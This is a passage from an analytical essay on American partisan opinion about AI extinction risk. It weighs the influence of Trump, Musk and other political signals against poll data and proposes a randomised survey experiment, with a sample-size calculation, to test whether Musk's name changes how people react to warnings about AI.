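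The effect of Trump's words is hard to separate from the effect of his being president, because he praised AI as a president whom Republicans supported and Democrats hated. His posts in September 2026 offer a better test, because until then he had mostly promoted AI without ridiculing people who feared it. If his statements matter in their own right, Republican belief in the danger should drop more after September than it did when he took office.

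### Other partisan signals

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI doesn't seem to have divided voters by itself, and most of them probably never heard of it. The order could have led Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, and their 2024 platform treated it as one. But in Pew's 2024 survey, Republicans and Democrats were within a point of each other in their confidence in AI companies, and OpenAI's reputation was nearly the same with both.

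David Sacks's complaint about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the claim that left-leaning donors secretly run the AI safety movement could matter a lot to a Republican senator or conservative podcaster deciding whom to talk to, but they are unlikely to have moved many voters directly. Fewer than half of voters had heard of Anthropic, which is in the news almost every day, so a network of charitable foundations must be almost unknown to them.

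The quarrel over Anthropic is a more public signal, but it had less effect than one might expect. If Republicans copied Trump's opinion of every AI company, Anthropic should be about as unpopular with them as OpenAI is with Democrats. Its gap of 1 point suggests that the dispute kept Republicans from warming to Anthropic without turning them against it. Many may have missed the dispute, since Alvarez and colleagues found that Republicans were 20 points less likely than Democrats to have heard of the company.

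Democrats also had reasons to worry about AI that were unrelated to any politician. In the Quinnipiac poll, 78 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected it to harm the environment. Jones asked people to explain their answers and found that the odds of someone mentioning water or electricity grew more than sixfold with each year. Democrats already cared more about pollution, so their concern about AI had more room to grow when it became associated with power stations. If this is why Democratic concern rose, the rise is weak evidence about fear of extinction, because a voter can hate data centres for their water use without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

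Age probably explains little of the widening gap between Democrats and Republicans. Axios points out that young voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs, and McClain and Park found that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, while older groups changed much less. But if young adults' share of Democrats were 10 percentage points higher than their share of Republicans, a 16-point rise among the young would widen the partisan gap by only 1.6 points (0.10 × 16). Most of the change must have come from Democrats and Republicans of the same age moving apart.

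### The case that Musk helped

Comparing Democrats with Republicans can't show whether Musk influenced both parties equally. He warned about AI for eight years before he joined the Republicans, and if he persuaded people in both parties, concern would have risen in each without changing the gap between them. In July 2023, three-quarters of each party believed that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Many of them must have heard that from somebody, and few people had said it as often or to as many listeners as Musk.

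Musk's early warnings don't seem to have turned the public against AI. In 2018, four years after he compared AI to summoning a demon, 41 percent of Americans supported its development and 22 percent opposed it, according to a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe that Jones quotes. But people can support a technology and still think it dangerous, as Musk does.

Musk may have been more persuasive on the right after 2022. Most Republicans liked him, and in April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson's viewers that AI could destroy civilisation. Someone who would have ignored that warning from a Democratic senator might have listened to him. That year 59 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, 13 points more than Democrats. But Republicans were already the more concerned party in 2021, before he changed sides, so he can't be the original cause of the gap. Religious belief, a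 dislike of rapid change or anger at technology companies could explain it without him.

Musk may have slowed Republicans' loss of concern about AI risk. By April 2025 Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on AI and was promoting AI as an American triumph, yet 53 percent of Republicans still said that AI will threaten the future of humanity. Trump has moved his voters further on many other subjects. Perhaps they found it harder to dismiss the danger as a left-wing scare when Musk, one of Trump's own advisers, kept putting the odds of annihilation at 20 percent.

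Musk may also have made the subject respectable for other conservatives. A Republican politician who worried about AI in 2025 could point out that the richest man in the party's coalition did too. But the Republicans who fought for AI rules, such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, mostly treated Musk as part of the problem, and they spoke more about jobs, children and human dignity than about his arguments. They might well have reached the same position if he had never spoken about AI. Commenting on Annenberg's spring survey, University of Pennsylvania political scientist Matt Levendusky said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do", according to ScienceBlog. That suggests a trusted Republican could influence public opinion, a chance Musk had in 2025 but hardly used.

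### How someone could test this directly

None of the survey questions quoted above mentions Musk, so the argument depends on comparing trends and dates. Jones publishes the written explanations that nearly 6,000 of his respondents gave for their answers. A quick way to improve the argument would be to count how many of them mention Musk and how many of those are Democrats, just as Jones counted mentions of water and electricity. If only a handful of Democrats mention Musk, he is unlikely to be an important reason for their views.

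A better test would be an experiment that shows people the sentence "Advanced AI could kill all humans" and randomly varies whether it appears with no name, Musk's name or Geoffrey Hinton's. If Musk's name hurts the message, Democrats who see it should agree less than those who see no name. Including Hinton would show whether they are reacting to Musk in particular or to any famous man who gives this warning. A second question, about trust in AI companies, could test whether the name also makes people think worse of the industry.

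This would take a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of d between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 × p(1 − p) / d² people in each, where p is the share who agree. For a five-point difference around 50 percent, that is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 1,600 people per group. Testing three versions of the sentence on two parties would require 9,600 people, about seven times as many as Quinnipiac interviewed.

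Even a good experiment would measure only how people react to Musk's name now, and most people have had years to notice that he worries about AI. If a Democrat stopped taking the danger seriously in 2022 because of him, she would be just as sceptical of a warning about AI shown without his name, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that he had made no difference to her.
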